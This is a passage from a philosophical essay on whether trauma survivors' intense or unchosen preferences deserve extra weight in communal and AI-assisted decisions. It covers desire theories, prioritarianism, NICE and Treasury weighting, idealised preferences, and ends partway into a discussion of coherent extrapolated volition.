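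The obvious explanation is urgency, which depends on how we describe what Ana and Emil each have at stake. Everyone needs food, and hardly anyone needs control over the music in the square. But if the opening bars make Emil panic so badly that he has stopped going to the market, his health and freedom of movement are at stake, and both belong on any reasonable list of basic interests. Ana would go no hungrier than her neighbours in a shortage, so only fear could give her a larger claim than theirs, and Emil is afraid too. When we compare their fears, urgency gives no general reason to put her extra claim above his.

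Urgency does better at explaining a different contrast. Suppose the town's music teacher wants the tune banned as intensely as Emil does because she considers it an insult to music, but she can hear it without ill effects. The meter gives the same reading for both, yet few people would think her claim to a ban is as strong as his. Similarly, Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that anyone has a reason to want his bad headache to stop, but other people have little reason to care whether he climbs Kilimanjaro, even if he badly wants to.

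A desire theorist can reply that if the climb matters to Nagel, it should matter to anybody who cares about him. That seems right for his friends but less convincing for strangers who have to pay for the expedition, and Ana, Emil and the music teacher are all asking for something that would burden other people. So the intensity of a survivor's wish may matter to the neighbours mainly as evidence of how much the survivor would suffer if it were not granted.

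The town also has more options if it looks at the interest behind a wish. Emil asks for a ban, but he may only need to know where and when the tune will be played, and then other people could still dance to it at weddings. Ana might sleep well with a full cellar of her own, which would cost far less than a reserve for the whole town. These are poor substitutes if all that counts is whether people get what they want, but they may be complete solutions if the town is responding to fear.

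They may also fail, and somebody has to judge whether they are enough. Chloe, who wants her park, has an interest in believing that a cellar would be enough for Ana. The more a planner replaces what survivors ask for with what it thinks they need, the more it gives up the respect for their judgement that made the desire theory attractive. The fairest approach is probably to let Emil and Ana say what would help, and to use the objective standard to limit how much others must give up for it.

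### A desire that never runs out

If stronger desires count for more, there may also be no limit to what they can require of others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Anyone trying to maximize total utility would have to keep giving to the monster until the others had nothing left. Parfit replied that we can't really imagine a being whose life is millions of times more worth living than ours, so our reaction to the case is weak evidence.

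Trauma could produce a much smaller monster. Suppose the town makes a similar choice every year, and building a reserve doesn't reduce Ana's fear. Each year another food store beats the park by 7 to 4. After ten years the town has ten stores, enough to outlast any likely siege, and still has no park. Each decision satisfied more desire than it frustrated, but Ben and Chloe have good reason to complain.

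On Scanlon's approach, the claim to food storage would weaken as the stores filled up, because the tenth store protects hardly anyone from hunger. Ana's fear would still be serious, but after ten years the town would have strong evidence that food stores don't relieve it. The monster is less of a problem for a standard based on need, since many needs can be met in full.

Nozick's example is unfair to Ana in one respect. His monsters already live superbly and get even more, while a survivor with an intense desire is often badly off. Some of the hostility to the monsters may come from concern for people who have less, and that concern could count in Ana's favour.

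### Expensive tastes that nobody chose

People who want to equalise satisfaction rather than maximise it face a different problem from the monster. In *What Is Equality?* (1981), Ronald Dworkin described Louis, who is as satisfied as everybody else until he sets out to acquire refined tastes. Afterwards he is miserable without plovers' eggs and vintage claret. A society committed to equal satisfaction would have to give him extra money, which Dworkin thought was plainly unfair to the others. He proposed giving people equal resources instead and leaving them to pay for their own tastes.

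Dworkin made an exception for cravings, meaning desires that people wish they didn't have. He treated these like disabilities, which can entitle a person to compensation. Ana may therefore be owed something if she regards her fear of hunger as an affliction, but not if she thinks the siege taught her to take food seriously. It seems odd that she should lose her claim by coming to respect her own reaction.

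In *On the currency of egalitarian justice*, Cohen (1989) argued against Dworkin that compensation should depend on whether people are responsible for their disadvantage, whether it comes from a taste or a disability. In his example, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, while Paul hates fishing and loves photography, which he can't afford. Cohen thought that if Paul could not have helped having these tastes, an egalitarian society should subsidise his photography, even though Paul is glad he loves it. Louis would get nothing, because he cultivated his taste on purpose.

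Cohen later extended compensation to some chosen tastes. He came to think it unreasonable, according to *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, to expect people not to develop tastes that rest on a judgement of value, such as the judgement that a kind of music is worth hearing. He still denied compensation for chosen tastes that are mere likings. *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* argues against this distinction on the grounds that no description of the two kinds of taste reveals a moral difference between them.

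Ana has a strong claim under either version of Cohen's view. She did not choose to starve in a siege, and her wish for security probably combines fear with a sincere judgement about what matters. If anyone deserves compensation for an unchosen desire, she seems to.

But this argument isn't specific to trauma. An heir who grew up in such luxury that ordinary food disgusts him didn't choose his upbringing any more than Ana chose hers, so if lack of choice is enough to justify compensation, he deserves it too. Someone who thinks Ana has a much better case than the heir must be relying on something else. They may think that her fear is worse than his disgust, or that security matters more than fine dining, in which case they are relying on urgency. Or they may think she deserves redress because the besiegers wronged her. That is a powerful reason, but it applies first of all to the besiegers,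 and it isn't obvious why Ben and Chloe should compensate her for what the besiegers did.

A society can also compensate someone for an unchosen disadvantage, with money, treatment or a well-stocked cellar, without giving them a larger say in what gets built. Cohen's reply therefore supports compensating Ana, but doesn't by itself support giving her preferences more weight.

### When the desire is for revenge

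Unchosen desires can be hostile as well as expensive. Felix, who also survived the siege, wants to keep the besiegers' grandchildren off the town council. He did not choose to feel this way, and Barceló's finding that wartime violence tends to increase hostility towards former enemies suggests that others will feel the same. Suppose his desire has an intensity of 7, and two of the grandchildren want to stand for the council, with an intensity of 3 each. A planner that only adds up desires would bar them, by 7 to 6.

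Some desire theorists would accept that barring the grandchildren is good for Felix. Heathwood points out that they can still criticise his desire on moral grounds. That is a reasonable reply about how well Felix's life is going, but it implies that something may really benefit him without giving other people a reason to provide it. Another strategy is to count only the desires people would have if they were fully informed, but as Heathwood observes, it is hard to see why information must remove every malicious desire. Felix, for example, may know everything about the grandchildren and still hate them.

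Harsanyi excluded such desires. In the chapter where he described imaginative empathy, he argued that a utilitarian should give no weight to clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view our obligations to other people come from general goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards Felix can't oblige anyone to help him hurt a third person. Felix would remain a full member of the moral community, but his hostile desires would not be counted.

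This gets the right answer about the council, but it is hard to reconcile with Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy. If a person's own preferences are the ultimate criterion of their good, a planner who leaves some of them out is no longer adding up everyone's good. Other utilitarians prefer to count every desire and trust that the victims' losses will outweigh the gains from malice. The figures for Felix show that they can't rely on this, especially if trauma makes hatred more intense or a town has many people like him. Harsanyi's exclusion therefore looks justified, but by a moral view about what people owe each other rather than by the preferences themselves.

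It is also hard to say which preferences are antisocial. Resentment is on Harsanyi's list, but Jean Améry, who survived Auschwitz, defended his own resentments in *At the Mind's Limits* (1966). He did not want to let them fade with time while the perpetrators had not faced the moral truth of what they had done. A survivor who wants war criminals brought to trial may feel exactly what Felix feels, and few people would want to ignore that survivor. The meter would read 7 whether Felix was moved by hatred, by fear that the families still hold the same loyalties, or by a belief that they have kept stolen property.

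In later work Harsanyi avoided some of these judgements by excluding all preferences about how other people should fare, including kind ones. A planner could apply that rule without examining anyone's motives. But if Ana were moving away and had nothing to gain from the reserve, the rule would also exclude her wish that no child in the town ever starve. A better test might be what the target of a desire would lose if it were satisfied. The grandchildren would lose the right to stand for office because of something their grandparents did, which is objectionable whether Felix is vengeful or merely frightened.

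Hardship can also make people want their own lives to go badly, as some survivors do because they feel so guilty about having lived. Skow shows that such a desire threatens the desire-satisfaction theory with a contradiction. Suppose a survivor's other desires contribute −6 to her welfare, and she wants, with an intensity of 10, to be badly off. If that desire is satisfied, her welfare is 10 − 6 = 4, so she is not badly off and the desire is not satisfied. If it is frustrated, her welfare is −10 − 6 = −16, so she is badly off and the desire is satisfied. Skow avoids the contradiction by allowing desires to be satisfied to a degree. Even then, hardly anyone would think the intensity of her desire gives them a strong reason to make her suffer.

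### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

If strength of desire doesn't determine strength of claim, the planner needs another way to rank claims. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, propose that AI systems should follow principles produced by a fair process. They reject two common alternatives, aligning a system with human intentions and making it helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that these goals give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and don't account for the need to justify its behaviour to the people it affects, who may have very different values.

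Gabriel and Keeling set out an earlier version in a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). They describe an aligned assistant as one that satisfies the moral claims of the relevant parties without disproportionately favouring the system, its user, its developer or society. They argue that deciding what is proportionate requires principles with the right kind of public support, because weighing the claims directly is not enough. They add that weighing may be the wrong approach for some conflicts, such as those over privacy, because people have rights.

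Ana would then offer her fear as a reason for a principle that Ben and Chloe could also accept, rather than entering it as a 7 in a sum. One method Gabriel and Keeling mention is to ask what people would choose in a hypothetical situation. Ben might consider which principle he would want if he didn't know whether he would be himself, Ana or Emil. He would probably want the town to make cheap adjustments for people with severe panic, in case he turned out to be Emil. He would be more wary of a principle that let one person's fear decide every budget. Felix's wish would fail early, since he could hardly expect the grandchildren to accept a principle that excluded them because of their ancestry.

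The right principles may also vary with what a system is for. *Positive Alignment* (2026) draws on Gabriel and Keeling to argue that the documents governing a model should contain standards that suit its social role and are justified through fair deliberation. Ana's personal assistant could reasonably take her side by helping her stock her cellar and draft her speech in favour of the reserve. Gabriel and Keeling accept that the idea of an assistant allows for some partiality towards its user. The town's planner works for all the residents, so it can't justify favouring Ana on those grounds.

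A fair process still has to decide how much say each person gets in drawing up the principles. If the town votes on a rule about public music, Emil is one resident among thousands. Most of the others will hear only a pleasant tune, so he would depend on their willingness to listen to him. Giving him a larger say because he has more at stake might be fairer, but the town would then have to judge the strength of his claim before it had agreed on principles for doing so.

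The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* uses Broome's theory of fairness to address this problem. It argues that a procedure should respect people's claims in proportion to their strength, and recommends introducing some randomness into algorithmic decisions. For example, if the ratio of Ana's claim to the reserve to her neighbours' combined claim to the park were 7 to 4, the town could hold a lottery that gave the reserve seven chances in eleven. Ben and Chloe would then have a real chance of getting their park, and over ten years of similar choices they would probably get it about three or four times.

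The lottery would also keep Ana's fear from determining every budget. But the 7 and the 4 measure how strongly people want something, and the town would have to replace them with measures of how strong each person's claim is before it could assign tickets. The man with the monument would then get fewer tickets than his devotion suggests, and Felix would get none.

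## Does a harder life give someone's interests extra weight?

The town could measure the strength of people's claims by how well their lives have gone, which is separate from how much they want something. The music teacher has a strong preference but a comfortable life. Dora starved for as long as Ana did, but she barely prefers the reserve to the park. If hardship itself strengthens a claim, it strengthens Dora's and not the music teacher's, however strongly each feels.

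### Priority for the worse off

Thomas Nagel imagined a parent choosing where to live. One child is healthy and would thrive in a suburb, while the other has a serious condition and could get treatment only in the city. In *Equality or Priority?*, a 1991 lecture, Parfit supposed that the city would leave the healthy child at a welfare level of 20 and the ill child at 10, while the suburb would leave them at 25 and 9. The suburb has the higher total, but Parfit described a reason to choose the city: "Benefitting people matters more the worse off these people are." Philosophers now call this view prioritarianism.

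Prioritarianism differs from valuing equality. Parfit compared the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. A prioritarian sees nothing good in making Ben's life as hard as Ana's, whereas someone who values equality for its own sake has to admit that this would be an improvement in one respect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the standard formula. The planner puts each person's lifetime welfare *w* through a function *g* and adds up the results:

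$$g(w_1)+g(w_2)+\ldots+g(w_n)$$

The function has to rise with welfare, but by less and less. The square root, for example, does this. Raising someone's lifetime welfare from 25 to 36 adds 1 to the total, because the square root rises from 5 to 6. Raising someone else's from 100 to 121 also adds 1, because the square root rises from 10 to 11. So a gain of 11 units for the first person is worth as much, morally, as a gain of 21 for the second.

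Suppose Ana's welfare is 25 and Ben's and Chloe's are 100 each. If we add up the square roots of their welfare, a small benefit to Ana counts for about twice as much as an equal benefit to either neighbour. If the reserve would give Ana 3 units and the park would give Ben and Chloe 2 each, the park adds more total welfare (4 units to 3), but the reserve adds more to the sum of square roots (0.29 to 0.20).

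The doubling applies to all of Ana's interests, including those the siege never touched. If she would gain as much from a swimming pool as Ben would from a library, she would get the pool. A prioritarian can defend this, since swimming is also a way to improve a life that has gone badly. But anyone who thinks Ana's interests should get extra weight when it comes to food but not swimming needs a different argument.

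Dora, who is also at 25, gets the same weight as Ana. But if the planner thinks she would gain only 1 unit from the reserve, her side scores 0.10 against 0.20 for the park, and she doesn't get it. Priority gives extra weight only to benefits the planner notices, which is a reason not to judge what Dora would gain by how much she asks for.

Matthew Adler, a legal scholar, uses the idea of claims to defend giving priority to people who are worse off. On his account, a person has a claim to whichever outcome is better for them, and when two people stand to gain equally, the one who is worse off has the stronger claim. Someone whose welfare would be the same either way has no claim. So if Ana had moved away and had nothing to gain from the reserve, her hard life would not give her a claim to it.

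The size of the extra weight is debatable. If the planner used logarithms instead of square roots, a small benefit to Ana would count four times as much as one to Ben. If it kept square roots but added 100 to everybody's welfare, the benefit would count only about 1.3 times as much. The planner therefore needs to know how far each life is above some meaningful zero, which it doesn't need to know to add up gains. Philosophers known as sufficientists also think that priority ends once people have enough, so for them the weight would depend on whether Ana has already reached that point.

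Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raise a different objection, about choices that affect only one person. In their example, a patient is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment and must choose a treatment before she knows which. One treatment would leave her with a well-being of 4 if the impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight. The other would leave her with 2 or 10. The second is better for her on average, by 6 to 5.5, but a planner that averages the square roots would choose the first, by 2.32 to 2.29. It is hard to see why the planner should give her the worse prospect when nobody else is affected. One reply is that priority is a rule for settling conflicts between people. If so, it gives the planner no reason to overrule someone about risks that only she will bear.

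### A whole life or the present moment?

People can disagree about whether a survivor who has fully recovered is badly off. The standard formula uses welfare over a whole life, as does Adler in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*. Other philosophers, notably Dennis McKerlie, have argued that how someone is doing at a particular time matters too.

Suppose that a lifetime's welfare is the sum of its years, that a good year adds 2 units, and that a year of starvation subtracts 10. Ben has 80 good years. Ana has 8 good years, 2 years of starvation in the siege, and then 70 more years. Each of those 70 years adds 2 units if she recovers at once, but only half a unit if she never recovers. The table shows the weight that a planner using square roots would give a small benefit to each of them today, relative to the same benefit to Ben.

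| | Lifetime welfare | Weight on the lifetime view | Weight on the momentary view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 160 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana, if she recovers | 136 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Ana, if she never recovers | 31 | 2.27 | 2 |

If Ana recovers, the lifetime view gives her interests extra weight until she dies, but only about 8%, because two terrible years are a small part of a long life. The figure would be higher if a year of starvation were worse than assumed here. On the momentary view, the recovered Ana's interests count the same as Ben's. If she never recovers, the two views nearly agree, and most of her extra weight comes from the seventy bad years after the siege.

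Suppose that the recovered Ana and Ben have equally painful toothaches, and there is only one painkiller. On the lifetime view, Ana should get it, while on the momentary view, they should toss a coin. Some people will feel that Ana has been through enough, and others that the siege is irrelevant to who should get the painkiller. The lifetime view looks worse if the other patient is Hugo, who is in agony after eighty very good years. Even if Ana's toothache is mild, the lifetime view implies that she should get the drug whenever it would do them both the same amount of good, which seems callous.

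One argument for the momentary view is that nothing the planner does today can help the child who starved. Parfit suggested in *Reasons and Persons* that when an adult's psychological links to their childhood are weak, benefits to the adult may not make up for burdens on the child. But people ordinarily think that a good old age can make up for a bad start. The momentary view can also give someone a worse life overall. Suppose the planner could raise one of Ana's sad years from 1 to 6, or one of her happy years from 9 to 15. A planner who scores each year by its square root would choose the sad year, because its score rises by 1.4 and the happy year's by only 0.9, although Ana would gain 6 from the happy year and only 5 from the sad one.

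It seems reasonable to give both views some weight, though there is no obvious way to decide how much. One of Gabriel's candidate principles favours the worst-off, and if Ana has recovered, she could be among them only on the lifetime view.

### What the besiegers owe

Neither view of time takes account of why a life went badly. Gita, who has moved to the town, starved as a child for as long as Ana did, but because of a harvest failure that was nobody's fault. If their lives have gone equally badly, a prioritarian planner gives their interests the same weight. The standard formula assigns two outcomes the same value if each person is as well off in one as in the other, whatever anybody did to bring them about. But the besiegers wronged Ana, so they owe her something that nobody owes Gita.

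Compensation requires someone who is responsible for the harm, or who has taken over the obligations of those who were. It doesn't depend on how well the victim is doing otherwise. Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that when a judge corrects a wrong, it makes no difference whether a good man has defrauded a bad one or the reverse. Similarly, the besiegers would still owe compensation to a survivor who had since become rich and happy, although priority would give her little or no extra weight. Priority also lasts for as long as a person is worse off, even after the compensation owed has been paid in full.

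The town itself would owe Ana repair if, for example, its council had ignored warnings and sold the grain abroad the winter before the siege. Filling a food reserve would then be a fitting way to make amends. Dora would have the same claim, even if she prefers the reserve only mildly. Neither would get extra influence over the swimming pool.

The planner should meet such a debt before it adds up anyone's welfare. If it recorded the debt as a multiplier on Ana's preferences instead, Ben and Chloe would lose a little in every decision, and the debt would never be settled.

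### Does priority count the same harm twice?

Ana's fear can affect the prioritarian sum in two ways. It makes the reserve a large benefit to her, and if it has spoiled much of her life, it also makes her worse off, which gives that benefit extra weight. A critic could object that the planner is counting the same misery twice.

Suppose Ana's life will contain 25 units of welfare if her fear continues and 36 if the reserve ends that fear. The planner counts each of the 11 extra units once. The first, from 25 to 26, adds 0.099 to the total, and the last, from 35 to 36, adds 0.084. Her fear determines how many units she gains, and her welfare level determines how much each unit adds, so considering both doesn't count the same gain twice.

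Parfit (1991), in *On giving priority to the worse off*, distinguished priority from the diminishing value of extra resources, which utilitarians already take into account when they measure benefits. Parfit argued that a gain in welfare itself matters less morally the better off a person already is. So a prioritarian can agree with a utilitarian about how much the reserve would help Ana and still give that help more weight.

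Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism really differs from utilitarianism. If a prioritarian adds up the square roots of everybody's welfare, we can call each square root "welfare" and the total becomes an ordinary utilitarian one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prioritarian can answer that we should choose a measure of welfare on independent grounds rather than to fit our moral conclusions. This is a good answer for anyone who has such a measure. But if it is unclear how a planner should put Ana and Ben on the same scale, it may also be unclear whether giving Ana's interests double weight corrects the planner's measurements or gives her priority.

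The planner could easily count sympathy for Ana twice. Suppose it sets the scale by asking residents how large a benefit to Ben would be worth as much as one unit for Ana, and they say two units because they feel sorry for her. If the planner treats this answer as a fact about her welfare and then applies a square root that doubles her weight again, her gains count four times as much as Ben's. Adding a bonus for survivors to a formula that already favours people with hard lives would also count hardship twice.

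### How governments weight disadvantage

Public bodies already give extra weight to disadvantage. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. It gives extra weight to treatments for severe conditions, judging severity by how much future health a patient loses under existing care. *NICE's severity modifier*, from the research organisation the Office of Health Economics, sets out the cut-offs.

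| Weight on each QALY | Share of future health lost | QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 85% | Less than 12 |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 95% | At least 18 |

If the two columns give different weights, NICE uses the higher one. A patient who would have had 20 more QALYs in normal health but now expects 2 has lost 90% of her future health, which gives a weight of 1.2. She has also lost 18 QALYs, which gives a weight of 1.7. NICE would therefore count one extra QALY from treatment as 1.7 QALYs.

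These weights replaced an earlier one of about 1.7 for life-extending treatments for people with less than two years to live. *From Health Technology Assessment to Clinical Guidelines*, by Gentilini, Hawksworth and colleagues, describes NICE as still applying the new weights in 2026. Money spent on one group of patients is not available for others, so NICE wanted the average weight to stay about the same. NICE's *Board meeting* papers from September 2024 report that the average had stayed about the same, and that NICE would investigate if it fell below 1.10 for two quarters in a row.

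NICE's approach considers only a patient's future, so it matches neither the lifetime view nor the momentary view. Wailoo (2024), in *A guide to calculating burden of illness for NICE Evaluations*, explains that the loss covers the remainder of a patient's life. If Ana fell ill after recovering, her childhood starvation would give her no extra weight. Who qualifies for a severity weight also depends on how NICE scores quality of life. By August 2026, NICE had adopted a new scoring method and commissioned a study of how the change would affect the number of decisions that qualify. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warned on behalf of the drug industry that the new method could restrict access to some medicines, particularly those that improve patients' lives without extending them.

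Governments also weight money. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to judging the costs and benefits of its proposals, weights each group's gains and losses to reflect the greater value of extra money to poorer households:

$$\text{weight}=\left(\frac{\text{national median income}}{\text{group's median income}}\right)^{1.3}$$

For a group with half the national median income, the weight is about 2.5, so £1,000 counts as roughly £2,500. For a group with twice the median, it is about 0.4. Officials must also present the unweighted figures. The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly extra income loses its value, based on a review of international evidence. The Treasury does not use it consistently. *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 to compare benefits at different dates. With that exponent, the poorer group's weight would be 2.

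The United States adopted a similar approach and then dropped it. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that the federal government's revised regulatory guidance, issued in November 2023, suggested weights with an exponent of 1.4 but still required agencies to show traditional estimates. The guidance applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024. In January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025) ordered officials to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version, which they did the following month. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) replaced the companion guidance on federal programmes with a version from 1992. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) still argued for a revision, with some caveats.

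While the American weights were in force, the economist Kip Viscusi argued in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* that they turned efficiency analysis into a tool for redistribution. Supporters replied that unweighted dollars are the biased measure. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), weights make a recorded dollar represent the same amount of welfare no matter who receives it.

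Acland and Greenberg, in *Elasticity of marginal utility of income for distributional weighting and social discounting*, distinguish "utility-weights", which correct for the fact that a dollar does more for a poor person, from "equity-weights", which express extra moral concern for the poor. The Green Book's formula produces utility-weights, so a utilitarian could use it without believing in priority. NICE's weights are closer to Parfit's idea, because NICE applies them to health benefits it has already measured. A government that used both kinds of weight would not be counting poverty twice, provided it estimated the value of money without asking people what would be fair.

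NICE and the Treasury weight measured disadvantage and ignore how badly anyone wants the benefit. Two patients with the same prognosis get the same weight, even if one is desperate and the other resigned. This is good for people like Dora, who lose out under any rule that gives stronger preferences more weight. NICE might count Ana's fear if it were severe enough to register as anxiety on a health questionnaire. But if she is healthy and has an average income, neither body would give her any extra weight, whatever happened to her as a child.

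### Does everybody still count for one?

John Stuart Mill credited Jeremy Bentham with the rule "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". A planner that gives Ana's benefits double weight seems to break this rule. Ben could ask why his enjoyable afternoon should matter half as much as an equally enjoyable afternoon of Ana's.

A prioritarian can reply that the same curve applies to everyone. If Ana is at 25 and Ben is at 100, the square roots of those numbers add up to 15, and the total would be the same if Ana and Ben changed places. If Ben had lived through the siege, he would have Ana's weight. A person's weight depends only on how well their life goes, so the rule meets the anonymity requirement that ruled out unequal votes.

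Ben may feel that this misses his point, since priority still gives equal benefits unequal weight. He is right about that, and Parfit openly accepted it. But Bentham's rule can also mean that each person has the same basic worth, which is compatible with priority. Arneson (2014) treats the belief that everyone has equal dignity as separate from any view about which outcomes are better. A doctor who sees the sicker patient first doesn't think that the other patient is a lesser person.

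His objection is stronger if the planner is counting votes. A vote on the town's principles is a judgement about how people should live together, and a happy childhood doesn't make Ben's judgement worth less. If Ana got two votes because of her hard life, the town would be treating her as his political superior, which is very different from taking more care over what happens to her. The residents could avoid this by keeping one vote each and voting on whether the planner should give priority to the worse off.

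Extra weight could also humiliate Ana. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson imagined a State Equality Board that sends people compensation along with letters explaining how inferior they are. She was attacking a different theory, but a planner that gives Ana priority still has to record that her life has gone much worse than her neighbours', and she may not agree. Using broad categories such as income or diagnosis would avoid judging her whole life, but it would miss her if she earned a normal wage and had never seen a doctor about her fear.

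## Would the preference survive recovery and reflection?

Giving priority to the worse off makes a benefit to Ana count for more, but it doesn't settle what would benefit her. If the siege distorted what she wants, a planner that builds the reserve for her sake may be giving extra weight to something that doesn't benefit her. Some philosophers therefore think only idealised preferences should count, meaning what people would want if they were better informed, thought more clearly or were free from distorting influences.

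The usual argument for idealising starts from desires based on mistakes. Suppose a thirsty person wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. Drinking would make them ill, so it seems wrong to say that getting what they want would be good for them. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, thinks we can explain this example without idealising. On his view, quenching the thirst is good in itself and bad overall only because being ill frustrates so many other desires. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, also argues that the standard reasons for counting only informed desires are flawed.

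Heathwood's reply works for many mistakes Ana might make. If living next to a food store would bring back memories of the siege, the planner can weigh that against her wish while still counting the wish in full. To justify discounting the wish itself, supporters of idealising need to show that something is wrong with it apart from its consequences. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought some desires produced by early deprivation were mistaken in this way.

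### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, and irrational otherwise. In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett quotes Brandt's definition of this procedure as a "process of confronting desires with relevant information", which the person calls to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time.

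Brandt's test excludes much of what happens in real therapy. The process can't rely on anybody's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, or artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because any of these could introduce someone else's values. Arneson, by contrast, requires a calm mood. If Ana could think calmly about food shortages only after a relaxation exercise, Brandt's test would not allow the exercise.

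The procedure is supposed to work by undoing learned associations. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, identifies discrimination as the most important technique for Brandt's argument. People who use it remind themselves how the thing they react to differs from similar things. So whenever Ana sees an empty shelf, she might remind herself how a late delivery differs from a blockade.

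Piper also summarises Brandt's examples of mistaken desires. Some rest on false beliefs, as when somebody wants to become a stockbroker to please parents who care more about their child's happiness. Others come from advertising or cultural bias instead of experience, such as a dislike of low-prestige work that would be satisfying. People also generalise from untypical cases, as when one bite leaves them expecting every dog to bite. Finally, severe early deprivation can produce a drive for whatever was missing. A poor child may grow up driven to accumulate wealth, a powerless one to accumulate power, and a neglected one to win recognition. Piper's summary doesn't mention hunger, but Ana's wish for a secure food supply fits this last pattern closely.

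Reflection probably wouldn't remove such desires, though. Piper points out that thinking about a poor childhood may strengthen a person's taste for wealth by giving them a reason to congratulate themselves, or that the taste may be too deeply embedded in their character to remove. Brandt knew that some desires might resist any treatment because people had learned them so firmly at an early age. He accepted the surprising result: "By my definition these qualify as rational."

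Under Brandt's test, whether a desire counts as rational may depend on how old the person was during the siege. Ana starved as a child, so her desire may be too deep for facts to change, and it would then count as rational. A neighbour who starved at thirty might have a shallower fear that vivid information would cure, so his desire would count as irrational. It is hard to see why a desire should have better standing because hardship fixed it more firmly. Sennett similarly objects that the test counts as rational the desire of alcoholics who can't stop drinking after losing their jobs and families. Sennett suggests that desires which facts can't affect might be neither rational nor irrational. If Ana's desire is like that, the planner can't use Brandt's test to decide how to treat it.

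The test could also rule out desires that seem perfectly healthy. Brandt worried that a broad version would make nearly every learned liking irrational, including a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother, because people could weaken these too by dwelling on how they acquired them. He replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reminders would diminish it. Piper objects that this is still a claim about a hypothetical process. We would have to wait to see what really happens, so nobody could say in advance which desires were rational.

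In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin (1991) adds that a desire can disappear for reasons that don't discredit it. Somebody who wants tripe for dinner might lose their appetite after repeatedly picturing where it comes from, but this would only show that they are squeamish. Hubin concludes that we should ask whether the desire should survive the facts, not whether it would. The distinction matters for Ana because the facts include what happened to her. If she had to picture the siege repeatedly in vivid detail, she might give up on the reserve to avoid thinking about food.

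### Railton's better-informed adviser

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) contains a version of idealisation that suits survivors better. In its example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind, history and circumstances, and who reasons perfectly about how to achieve his aims. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

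Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus, the idealised Lonnie, would want himself to want if he were back in the ordinary Lonnie's position. This can differ from what Lonnie-Plus wants for his idealised self. He already knows everything, so he has no use for more information, but he might well want the ordinary Lonnie to have some.

Suppose Ana-Plus knows exactly how unlikely another siege is and has no fear of one. If the planner adopted the preferences Ana-Plus has for herself, it might choose the park. But Ana-Plus also knows that Ana is still afraid, how often she lies awake, and whether a full store would let her sleep. She could therefore want Ana to have the reserve, even though she wouldn't need it herself. If she knew that no amount of stored food would help, she might want Ana to seek treatment instead. On Railton's approach, Ana's fear helps determine what is good for her, so the planner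 can't ignore it just because a better-informed person wouldn't feel it.

Philosophers have several objections to such advisers. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubted that one mind could appreciate what many different lives are like, since experiencing some of them would change its reaction to the others. He also worried that an idealised person might see their ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and decide that such a limited life was not worth living. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that full information could change someone's personality so much that the original person would have no reason to accept the changed person's advice. Ana might see no reason to accept advice from someone who knows every fact about hunger but has never been frightened by it.

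Don Loeb posed a related dilemma, described in MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008). If the test uses only information that Ana could absorb, the resulting desires are still recognisably hers, but they may be wrong because she has missed something important. If it uses an adviser with superhuman powers, the adviser will miss nothing, but it is less clear why the adviser's desires should determine what is good for Ana. Railton also acknowledged that measurement is difficult, because giving people the necessary knowledge might disturb the psychology we wanted to learn about.

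Better information does not guarantee decent desires either. Railton accepted this, and preferred to criticise cruel desires as immoral rather than deny that satisfying them could be good for the person who has them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed using idealised preferences on a much larger scale. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an extremely powerful AI would act on humanity's idealised preferences where they agree. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) does not discuss trauma, and the proposal was never meant for a town budget. But it is relevant to Ana because one of its ideas would increase the influence of strong feelings and another could remove those feelings.

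The idea is like Railton's. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not his "volition", Yudkowsky's word for what he would choose if he knew better. To work out a person's volition, the AI would have to estimate what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would also model people growing up further together, because they learn from each other and may become kinder as they do.

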